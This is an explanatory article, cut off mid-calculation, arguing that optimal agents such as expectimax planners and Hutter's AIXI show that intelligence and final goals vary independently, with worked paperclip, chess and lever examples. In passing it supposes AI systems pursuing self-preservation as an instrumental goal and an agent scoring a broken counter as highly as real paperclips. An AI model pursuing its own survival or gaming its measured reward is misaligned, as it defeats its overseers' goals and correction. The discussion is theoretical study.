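# Optimal agents with arbitrary utility functions as existence proofs for the orthogonality thesis

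## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from constructed agents

The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is and what it ultimately aims at can vary independently. In principle, a mind could be superb at working out how to get things done whether its only ultimate aim was the welfare of humanity, a count of the grains of sand on a beach, or the manufacture of paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It comes up mostly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where it is used to counter the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become benevolent of its own accord.

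One argument for the orthogonality thesis is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving an example. Theorists have defined idealized agents that can be given any goal from a wide class and then pursue it as well as possible. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's optimal agent for an unknown world, which no computer program could run exactly. If such agents count as intelligent, and if the goals they are given are really theirs, then these combinations of intelligence and goals exist, at least as mathematical objects. Müller and Cannon (2021) recount in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Fox and Shulman took AIXI as their general model of intelligent behaviour in a 2010 paper, *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* and Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital,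 give fuller versions of the argument.

### Agents, goals and utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment, which is whatever turns actions into inputs, returns a percept eₜ. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. A policy is a rule that specifies in advance which action the agent will take after every possible history. For a chess program, the history is the moves played so far, and the policy gives a next move for every position that could arise.

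A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Filling in a tax return is an instrumental goal for almost everyone, because people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. The thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom argues separately that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, such as self-preservation, and that argument assumes that final goals vary.

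To make a goal precise enough to calculate with, theorists write it as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The stock example in Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, is an agent whose utility equals the total number of paperclips in the universe, so that nothing else affects it. Because actions rarely have certain results, the agent has to weigh outcomes by their probability. The expected utility of a policy π is

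EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · u(h)

where the sum runs over the possible complete histories h, P(h | π) is the probability of history h if the agent follows π, and u(h) is its utility.

Suppose one policy yields ten paperclips for certain, while another yields thirty with probability ½ and none otherwise. If utility is the number of paperclips, the expected utilities are 10 and 15, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the second policy. If utility is instead 1 for any outcome with at least one paperclip and 0 for all others, the expected utilities are 1 and ½, and the agent chooses the first. The agent makes the same predictions and calculates expected utility in the same way in both cases, so the change in its choice comes only from the utility function.

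### Bostrom's statement and his qualifications

Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any degree of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Possible agents are then points on a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess computers, which differ enormously in strength but all share one goal. They also doubt that either intelligence or goals lie along a single dimension, so the graph is best taken as a metaphor.

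Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. He avoids using "rationality" on its own because some philosophers also require a rational person's ends to be reasonable.

Bostrom qualifies his statement of the thesis twice with "more or less", and he gives several reasons. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. To be the agent's own and not just stored data, a goal may also have to be connected to the agent's decision-making, which takes processing power. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon likewise read the qualification as an allowance for paradoxical goals, not as a hint that ethics sets a limit.

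Bostrom's own support for the thesis is philosophical. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, the knowledge that comes with intelligence could not by itself give an agent a goal. But Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on this, and he lists ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs carried. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or somebody might build a powerful optimizing system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

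In his constructive argument, Armstrong sets aside the dispute over moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, on the grounds that nobody can currently settle it empirically. He asks instead which motivations a person could write into a machine. If one can specify an intelligent agent with a given goal, theories of motivation have to allow for such an agent.

### Four meanings of "possible"

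Take a mind far more intelligent than any human whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Someone who calls such a mind possible could mean four different things:

- It is *logically possible*: its description contains no contradiction.
- It is *physically possible*: some arrangement of matter, obeying the laws of our universe and using no more time and memory than the universe affords, would be that mind.
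- It is *buildable by us*: people could make one with methods they have or could develop.
- It is *likely to be built*: people will probably make one, on purpose or by accident.

Each claim on the list is stronger than the ones above it and needs its own evidence. For example, a machine that completes infinitely many calculations in a second involves no obvious contradiction, but no known physics permits it. Similarly, people could build a cathedral out of paperclips, but nobody expects this to happen.

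Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility. He writes in a footnote that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to make the intelligence. Armstrong also claims that agents with more or less any goal can exist within our universe. For agents that humans could build, he defends only the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on their goals, and he says that his arguments raise the probability of the full thesis without proving it. He observes that particular teams will build the first AIs with particular aims and methods, and that for those teams the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

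Readers easily confuse these meanings. Sasha Cooper, in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), partly blames the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a statistical claim about minds that exist or will exist. Cooper polled members of the effective altruism community on what the thesis implied. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and, as Cooper admits, the first question was ambiguous, but the results suggest that even people who know the thesis disagree about what it claims.

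### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place the constructive argument runs as follows.

1. There is a procedure that, for every utility function in some class, yields a policy.
2. An agent that follows this policy is highly intelligent.
3. The agent has the supplied utility function as its final goal.
4. The class of utility functions covers more or less any goal.

Therefore, for more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible.

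5. What holds for agents without limits on time and memory holds for agents with such limits too.

Therefore, for more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist in our universe.

The procedure in premise 1 is essentially "compute EU(π) for every policy and follow the one with the highest value". The goal enters only through u, so anyone can replace one utility function with another. A best policy may not exist when the interaction goes on forever, so its existence needs a proof. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove it for a generalized AIXI and every continuous utility function. "Continuous" here means, roughly, that two histories that agree for long enough receive nearly the same utility.

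Hutter makes the boldest claim for premise 2 in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he writes that there are strong arguments for regarding AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The premise also depends on what intelligence means. If it means success at achieving given goals, the best policy for a goal is highly intelligent. Müller and Cannon object that a general intelligence of the human kind can also reflect on its goals and revise them, and a reader who agrees will reject the argument at this premise.

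Premise 3 needs support, because a function can appear in a formula without describing what the agent pursues. Armstrong uses an informal test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. An optimal policy does well on this test if it is able to bring about the outcome. But the test doesn't settle whether the agent pursues paperclips or inputs that look like paperclips, and an agent that knows the world only through its percepts might pursue either.

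Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" allows some exceptions to premise 4. Armstrong uses it to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to store or check.

Premise 5 differs from the others because it moves the argument from mathematical objects to physical ones. Yudkowsky grants that the constructed minds use huge amounts of computing power. He replies that there is no known reason why agents that maximize worthwhile happiness should have counterparts with limited resources while agents that maximize paperclips have none. This puts the burden on the sceptic to say which goals agents with limited resources cannot have, and why. The reply is not a proof. Someone who rejects premise 5 can still accept everything before it, but is left with only the logical possibility in Bostrom's footnote.

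The constructed agents are all maximally intelligent, whereas the thesis covers every level of intelligence. Armstrong argues that one can always make an agent less intelligent, so only the claim about high intelligence is worth defending. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, given the two exclusions just mentioned. He also takes "freely vary" to describe which agents can exist, not to imply that a given agent could change its goal or its intelligence at will.

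### One agent for each goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, for more or less every goal, there is at least one possible agent that is highly intelligent and has that goal. This would be true even if each goal needed its own agent design. The constructive argument therefore provides more than the thesis requires, since it gives a single method for constructing agents for the whole class of goals.

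It also follows that a design that cannot take some goal is not a counterexample to the thesis. Yudkowsky makes this point with AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that limits computing time and program length. As formulated, AIXI-tl can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, and it would not be easy to rework it into an agent that pursues the creation of massive diamonds in the external world. Because this is a limitation of one architecture, it does not refute the thesis. A critic would have to show that no architecture can combine a given goal with high intelligence, and do so for more goals than the qualifier "more or less" allows as exceptions.

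*Orthogonality is expensive* also warns against confusing orthogonality in design, which means that someone can construct an agent for any goal, with orthogonality at runtime, which means that one working agent can switch between arbitrary goals. Finding that a particular kind of machine needs a lot of resources to switch goals doesn't weaken the thesis.

### What a single instance can refute

The claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind will value X is universal, so a single counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky calls such claims inevitabilist. One of his examples is that any AI, however people build it, will end up pursuing only its own survival. Another is that an AI set to make paperclips would reflect on the goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. An agent that maximizes expected utility for whatever utility function it receives is a counterexample to both, because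 its procedure has no step for assessing the function.

The same agents are a problem for what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism, the doctrine that knowing what is right motivates anyone who knows it. A paperclip maximizer could predict with great accuracy everything that people say and think about right and wrong, use those predictions, and go on making paperclips. A defender of the doctrine can reply that the machine does not truly understand rightness. This reply preserves the doctrine, but the doctrine can then no longer be used to predict what the machine will do.

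An optimal agent with an arbitrary utility function refutes a convergence claim only if the claim covers such agents. A believer in convergence can narrow the claim to minds that run on physical hardware, minds that can inspect and rewrite themselves, or minds produced by evolution or training. An agent with unlimited computing power and a stipulated goal belongs to none of these classes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, rejects the absolute separation of intelligence from values as highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because a living thing's needs shape what it learns. AIXI did not evolve, so one could consistently hold this view of evolved minds and grant that AIXI is possible and intelligent.

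Constructed agents also can't refute claims about frequency, such as "most intelligent minds value X" or "more intelligence makes X more likely", because these claims are compatible with any number of constructed exceptions. A constructed agent shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee a particular goal. Tarsney claims no more than this when he writes, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that success in training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals".

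If the orthogonality thesis is true, an agent's intelligence guarantees neither good goals nor bad ones. The procedure that serves a utility function for paperclips would serve one for human welfare equally well, if someone could write that function down. Yudkowsky therefore treats the thesis as a premise both for the claim that it is possible to build a nice AI and for the claim that an AI whose builders get it wrong will not decide to be nice anyway.

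### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky distinguishes two strengths of the thesis with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. They would still eat, and they would grow food and do research where that helped. Predicting how many paperclips a policy would produce, and finding a policy that would produce many, are therefore tractable problems, meaning that a mind can make progress on them with resources it could really have. Some goals are intractable even with payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible.

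The *weak form* of the thesis is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable. The *strong form* adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. The only difficulty in its thinking is finding policies that score well, and having paperclips as a final goal doesn't make that harder. If so, an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at it as a superintelligence that is paid to make them. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being too unintelligent in some respect to notice that they are pointless.

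Yudkowsky defines the difficulty of a goal narrowly so that the thesis is not true by definition. It includes only the difficulty of finding external actions that achieve the goal, not that of remaining loyal to the goal or designing a successor that shares it. If those last two tasks turned out to be especially hard for every goal except kindness to sapient life, he would count this as evidence against orthogonality.

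For agents that score every policy, the strong form of the thesis is almost self-evident. The paperclip version has no part that the benevolent version lacks, and the two differ only in how much computation it takes to evaluate u. We can infer little from this about minds with limited resources, because they have to rely on shortcuts that an agent able to check every policy doesn't need, and a shortcut may suit one goal better than another.

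Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction, which concerns the agent's environment. Their strong thesis is that more or less any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, and their weak thesis is that more or less any combination is possible in at least some environments. They argue that an agent among powerful rivals may serve its present goal best by visibly rewriting its utility function, so that others can trust its promises. They present this as a counterexample only to their strong thesis, and agree that orthogonality holds fully for an agent with no rivals to fear.

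### A calculator outside the universe

Armstrong gives two constructions of his own. In the first, he attaches a reward signal to a measurable goal, so that the agent receives a number for bringing about what the goal describes, and gives the signal to AIXI. This replaces a goal about the world with a goal about a number in the agent's input, a change that needs separate scrutiny. The second construction uses no reward signal. Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with arbitrarily large computing power and a decent grasp of the laws of physics, that computes the future. He compares it to Pierre-Simon Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present, except that Armstrong's version also reasons with probabilities. The supercomputer advises an obedient agent inside the universe that has a measurable goal.

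Armstrong sketches this pair in only a couple of sentences, but the details are easy to fill in. For each action open to the agent, the calculator predicts how the universe would continue, using probabilities where the laws of physics don't determine the outcome. It scores the resulting futures by the agent's goal and recommends the action with the highest expected score, which the agent then takes. The calculator does all the prediction and has no goals of its own, while the agent supplies the goal and needs little intelligence beyond the ability to follow advice. Armstrong counts a system as intelligent if it can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, whatever its inner workings, and by that criterion the pair is as intelligent as anything could be. Replacing the agent with one that has a different goal would not change the calculator's physics.

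Given this construction, anyone who denies the thesis at this level of idealization would have to hold that a machine able to predict the consequences of actions when pursuing one goal would lose that ability when the predictions were used for another. Armstrong raises the same objection later in the paper using "oracles", superintelligent systems that only answer questions. He argues that connecting an oracle to a human-level AI with some goal would produce a superintelligence with that goal.

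The construction owes much of its clarity to the calculator being outside the universe it computes. The calculator never has to predict its own workings, and nothing that happens can damage or alter it. No physical mind has these advantages. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true "in the extreme theoretical case", but he immediately concedes that such agents are either impossible in practice or would need incredibly large computing resources. To extend the argument to minds that could exist in our world, he imagines an unlimited agent designing a limited one, which in effect defends premise 5.

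## Exhaustive search with a known model of the world

Armstrong doesn't say how his calculator outside the universe would do its computation. For a world with finitely many possibilities, a short procedure is enough. The agent lists every possible sequence of events up to some final step, scores each one, and works backwards from the end to find its best action now. Computer scientists call this method expectimax because it alternates between taking expectations (averages weighted by probability) and taking maxima.

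The agent needs a finite set of actions, a finite set of possible percepts, and a horizon m, the number of steps after which the interaction ends. It also needs a model P(e | h, a), which gives the probability of percept e if the agent takes action a after history h, and a utility function u over complete histories, which are m steps long. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Write down every action the agent could take, every percept that could follow each action, every action it could take next, and so on for m steps. The result is a branching tree in which each path from the root to a tip is one complete history.
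2. Write the utility u(h) at each tip.
3. Move back towards the root. Wherever the environment is about to respond, write the average of the numbers on the branches ahead, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Wherever the agent is about to act, write the largest of the numbers ahead and mark the action that leads to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until you reach the root. The marked actions are the agent's policy.

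If V(h) is the number at history h, a recursive formula covers the whole procedure:

V(h) = u(h), if h is complete

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) · V(hae), otherwise

where hae is the history h extended by action a and percept e. Unfolding the formula gives a chain of alternating maxima and sums with u at the end. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both write the optimal action as such a chain, with a sum of rewards in place of u. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, keeps the utility function general. He lets it score the whole sequence of inputs and says that the result may be viewed as "the formula for intelligent action".

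### Why an optimal policy always exists

We can prove by induction on the number of steps left that V(h) is the highest expected utility any policy can achieve after history h, and that taking the marked actions achieves it.

With no steps left, the history is complete and its utility is u(h) whatever the policy, so the claim holds.

Now suppose that the claim holds whenever n steps are left, and take a history h with n + 1 steps left. A policy that takes action a reaches history hae with probability P(e | h, a), and by supposition its expected utility there is at most V(hae). Its expected utility at h is therefore at most Σₑ P(e | h, a) · V(hae). V(h) is the largest of these sums over all the actions, so no policy has an expected utility greater than V(h). Choosing at random doesn't help, because an average is never greater than the largest number in it. The agent's expected utility is exactly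 V(h) if it takes the action with the largest sum and follows the marked actions afterwards. The claim therefore holds with n + 1 steps left, and so for any finite number of steps.

The proof uses the utility function only in the case with no steps left, and it requires only that the function assign a number to each complete history. Premise 1 of the constructive argument therefore holds in this finite setting for every utility function on complete histories.

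The induction cannot start without a last step. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which no best policy exists. An agent receives a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and zero if it never does. Whichever step it plans to act at, acting one step later would be better. If the same agent has a horizon of 100 steps, its best policy is to act at step 100, for a utility of 0.99.

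In textbook problems, the utility is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and the action taken. A theorem in *Markovian Policy*, also proved by working backwards from the last step, shows that the best action then depends only on the current state. This does not hold for arbitrary utility functions. An agent that wants to make an even number of paperclips over a week has to keep track of what it has made so far, and a stranger goal might depend on every detail of the past. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore treats each complete history as a separate state, so no state occurs twice in the agent's lifetime. This makes the search longer but does not affect the proof.

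### Clips and staples

Suppose an agent runs a workshop for one job and first chooses machine A or machine B. Machine A draws good wire with probability 0.5 and bad wire otherwise, and the agent sees the wire before deciding whether to make paperclips or staples. Good wire yields 4 paperclips or 2 staples, and bad wire yields 1 paperclip or 1 staple. Machine B always uses the same wire, which yields 2 paperclips or 3 staples. There are six complete histories, and the table scores them for three goals.

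| Machine and wire | Product | Result | Most clips | Most staples | Fewest clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | clips | 4 clips | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| A, good | staples | 2 staples | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, bad | clips | 1 clip | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A, bad | staples | 1 staple | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | clips | 2 clips | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | staples | 3 staples | 0 | 3 | 0 |

For the agent that wants the most clips, the better choice is worth 4 with good wire and 1 with bad wire. Machine A is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Machine B is worth 2, so the agent chooses A and makes clips with whatever wire it gets.

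For the agent that wants the most staples, machine A is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and machine B is worth 3, so the agent chooses B and makes staples.

The agent that wants the fewest clips makes staples in every situation, because staples always score 0 and clips always score less. Both machines are then worth 0, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first option alphabetically.

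Between these three runs, only the scoring line changed:

- Most clips: u(h) = number of clips in h
- Most staples: u(h) = number of staples in h
- Fewest clips: u(h) = −(number of clips in h)

The tree, the probabilities, the averaging and the maximizing are the same for all three. Yudkowsky suggests viewing a paperclip maximizer as built entirely from factual questions, such as how many paperclips would result from a given action. On this view, the clip maximizer and the staple maximizer do not disagree about anything, because they agree on what each machine would produce and neither has an opinion about what is valuable that the other could correct.

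A less natural goal shows why the agent must work through the tree in the right order. Let utility be 1 if the job ends with exactly four clips or exactly one staple, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to choose machine A, then make clips if the wire is good and staples if it is bad. This policy always succeeds, whereas an agent that had to choose a product before seeing the wire would succeed only half the time. The procedure finds the better policy because it takes the maximum over products for each kind of wire before averaging.

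Calculating the expected utility of every policy, as in the first statement of the constructive argument, would give the same answers. A policy here specifies a machine, and a product for each of the three situations that could follow, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Working backwards takes only four comparisons, one for each choice the agent might face.

### Shannon's perfect chess player

Complete search was part of computer chess from the start. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could in principle play a perfect game by considering all its possible moves, then all the opponent's replies, and so on to the end of every possible game. The tree of moves is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the machine can work backwards from these results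 to determine whether the current position is won, drawn or lost.

Every position falls into one of these three classes, a fact Shannon described as, for practical purposes, "of the nature of an existence theorem". He knew that the opening position had a correct verdict, but not what it was. Two players with unlimited intellects, he wrote, would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. He calculated that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

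The workshop involves chance, but chess involves an opponent, so Shannon's machine takes a minimum at the opponent's turns instead of an average. Taking the minimum amounts to assuming that Black wants White's score to be as low as possible. If a programmer reversed the scores to make White try to lose, the machine would also start to predict that Black was trying to lose. To change only White's goal, the programmer would have to put Black's behaviour into the model of the world, as expectimax does.

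Shannon then designed a program that could run. It looks only a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting positions are, for example by counting a queen as 9 and a rook as 5. One subprogram calculates the estimate, and a separate master program does the maximizing and minimizing. Shannon noted that changing the numbers in the estimate would easily change the machine's style of play. This resembles the swap of scoring lines in the workshop, but the estimate also reflects knowledge about how to reach the goal. A queen counts as 9 because experience shows that an extra queen helps to win games. Giving the program a different goal would therefore require new knowledge about which positions lead to it, whereas a complete search would require only new scores for finished games.

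*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, uses Shannon's paper to explain the value of an algorithm that nobody can run. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the Turk, but he also believed that no machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't follow necessarily from the one before. Complete search removes this difficulty because it covers every possible reply, so the machine doesn't need to predict which one will come. Even so, the computer Deep Blue did not defeat the world champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, and getting there required several new ideas, including a method for skipping branches that cannot affect the result.

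Enumerating every position has worked for some smaller games. In *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2017) reports that researchers solved the board game Awari in 2002 by storing all of its roughly 889 billion positions, and that they have built complete tables for chess endings with up to five pieces.

The history of chess supports the claim that an impractical procedure can correctly describe what a task involves. It is weaker evidence for premise 5, which says that what holds for unlimited agents also holds for limited ones. Deep Blue showed that an agent running on real hardware could pursue one goal, winning at chess, but the orthogonality thesis requires the same to be true of more or less every goal.

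### What the workshop leaves out

Chess satisfies every assumption of the procedure except the one about computing power. The rules are a complete and correct model of the game, checkmate depends only on the board, which the program represents directly, and the computer is not part of what it models. None of these conditions holds for an agent acting in the physical world.

The workshop's histories contain entries such as "4 clips" because whoever set up the example put them there. A real agent would perceive camera images or readings from a counter, and a utility function over those percepts might score a broken counter as highly as a pile of clips. Naming a utility function also doesn't specify it. *Unbounded analysis* describes a programmer who writes all of a chess program except the part that determines how good a move is, and only then discovers that they have the phrase "the ideal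 goodness of a move" but no specification of it. Someone who writes u for "human welfare" could be in the same position. The existence proof covers any such function that exists, but it doesn't show how to write one down.

Like Armstrong's calculator, the agent is not part of the world it models, so machine A may produce bad wire but can't damage the agent. Omohundro acknowledges that the formula becomes subtler to define once a system can sense and modify its own structure.

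Premise 2, which says that the constructed agent is highly intelligent, depends most on the assumption that the model is correct. Suppose the true probability of good wire is 0.2, but the agent's model still has it as 0.5. The clip maximizer will choose machine A as before, but A now yields only 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 clips on average, against 2 from machine B, so the agent does worse than it could have despite planning perfectly. The same mistake doesn't affect the staple maximizer's results, because machine B is better for staples however often the wire is good. How much a false belief reduces an agent's performance can therefore depend on its goal, even when the planning procedure is identical.

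An agent that is given a correct model does no learning, and learning is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the assumption of a completely known environment unrealistic, and says that the ease of finding the best policy is unremarkable because this assumption has "trivialized everything". Exhaustive search shows that skill at planning is compatible with any utility function. A critic could accept this and still hold that an agent that had to learn how the world works would acquire particular goals along the way. Answering that critic requires an agent that starts without knowing which world it is in.

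## AIXI, the optimal agent for an unknown world

AIXI begins without knowing how its world works and learns by acting in it. Marcus Hutter defined it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. He kept the expectimax procedure but replaced the known model of the world with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce. He wrote the mixture as ξ (xi), and "AIXI" is AIξ in Latin letters.

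### Actions, observations and rewards

At each step t, AIXI receives a percept made up of an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₜ. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its future rewards. In Hutter's picture, people would eventually provide the rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and some maximum.

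The agent has to look further ahead than its next reward. Hutter's example is a series of chess games in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins. An agent that cared only about the reward for its next move would have no reason to prefer one opening to another. It would play badly even if it received small rewards for capturing pieces, since it would never give up a pawn to win a queen two moves later.

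### Solomonoff's weights

AIXI takes its method of prediction from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict the next bit of a sequence without knowing what process generates it. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and choose the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so a 3-bit program has a chance of 1/8 and a 5-bit program a chance of 1/32. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

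ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. In the code for this computer, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

Hutter describes the idea as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. The programs "repeat 01 forever" and "print 01 three times, then print only 1s" both fit the bits 010101. Both stay in the sum, but the second needs extra bits to describe the switch, and each extra bit halves its weight.

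The method works well because it can make only a limited number of bad predictions. Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence has K bits. That program always fits the data, so the probability the method assigns to the sequence so far never falls below 2^(−K). Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability of ½ or less, the probability of the sequence so far at least halves, so this can happen at most K times. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the method makes at most 1,000 such predictions, however long the sequence continues.

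### From sequences to environments

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas AIXI's actions affect what it sees next. Hutter therefore uses programs that read actions and print percepts. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment, and its percept at step t can depend on the actions up to aₜ but not on later ones. The weights are the same as before, so the mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

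where the sum runs over every program q that responds to the actions a₁…aₜ with the percepts e₁…eₜ.

These programs are deterministic, but a weighted mixture of them can represent chance. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n coin tosses, and writing one into a program makes the program about n bits longer. Each record therefore gets roughly the weight 2^(−n) that a fair coin would give it. A second definition includes chance directly by mixing probabilistic environments ν with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two definitions as equivalent, although they may give different numbers. Under either definition, AIXI assumes only that some program could compute its environment's probabilities.

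AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule. If ν(h) is the probability that environment ν would produce the percepts in history h in response to the actions in h, the weight of ν after h is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Environments gain weight if they made the actual percepts likely, and the others lose it. For a deterministic program, ν(h) is 1 if the program agrees with the history and 0 if it doesn't, so the program is either kept or ruled out. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that conflict with the history.

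### The formula

AIXI puts the mixture where expectimax had a known model. At step t it takes the action

aₜ = arg maxₐ Σₑ maxₐ Σₑ … maxₐ Σₑ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the horizon, the last step whose reward counts.
- The alternating "maxₐ" and "Σₑ" are the maxima and averages of expectimax, one pair for each step from t to m. The term on the right supplies the probabilities that turn the sums into averages.
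- "arg max" means the action that gives the largest value.
- rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the horizon, with each reward read off the corresponding percept.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence of percepts, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over the programs that fit. The percepts and actions before step t are the ones in the agent's actual history.

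The formula needs no separate learning step, because fixing the past percepts removes every program that conflicts with them. The weights of the remaining programs determine the averages. Dividing these weights by ξ(h) would turn them into probabilities, but ξ(h) is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action the agent chooses.

Later versions often use discounting instead of a fixed horizon. Leike and Hutter multiply the reward at step t by a number γₜ and require the sum γ₁ + γ₂ + … to be finite. The agent then maximizes γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …, with no last step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies that agree for the first k steps can differ in value by no more than the share of the total discount weight that remains after step k. With γₜ = 2^(−t), the steps after the tenth carry less than a thousandth of the total weight. An optimal policy exists for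 such an agent, and it cannot keep gaining by delaying an action, as the agent with no best policy could in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces a left lever and a right lever, and only two programs fit what it has seen. In program A, which is 3 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In program B, which is 5 bits long, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

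The left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the right lever has an expected reward of 0.2. The agent pulls left. If the true environment is B, the agent receives a reward of 0, which program A cannot produce. The agent then discards A, is certain of B, and pulls right from then on.

If "number of zeros seen" replaces "total reward" in the formula, the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever now has an expected count of 0.2 zeros and the right lever 0.8, so this agent pulls right. In environment B it sees a 1, discards program A, and pulls left from then on to collect zeros. The two agents choose opposite levers at every step, but they start with the same probabilities, update them by the same rule, and reach the same correct belief after one pull.

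The workshop left open whether learning would bring particular goals with it. These agents learn using only the prior, the actions and the percepts, not the number they are trying to increase. In a full version of AIXI, many more programs would fit, including ones in which the levers swap roles after a thousand pulls, so the agent would never be quite certain of B, but its goal would still play no part in the updating. Counting zeros is about as simple as a goal can be, so this does not show whether goals in general can be replaced this way.

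Both levers here reveal which program is true, so the agents have no need to experiment. Suppose instead that the left lever pays ½ in both programs, while the right lever pays 0 in A and 1 in B. With one pull remaining, the reward-seeking agent pulls left, because ½ is more than 0.2. With n pulls remaining, always pulling left yields 0.5n. Trying the right lever first and then using the better lever yields

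0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) + 0.2 × n = 0.6n − 0.4

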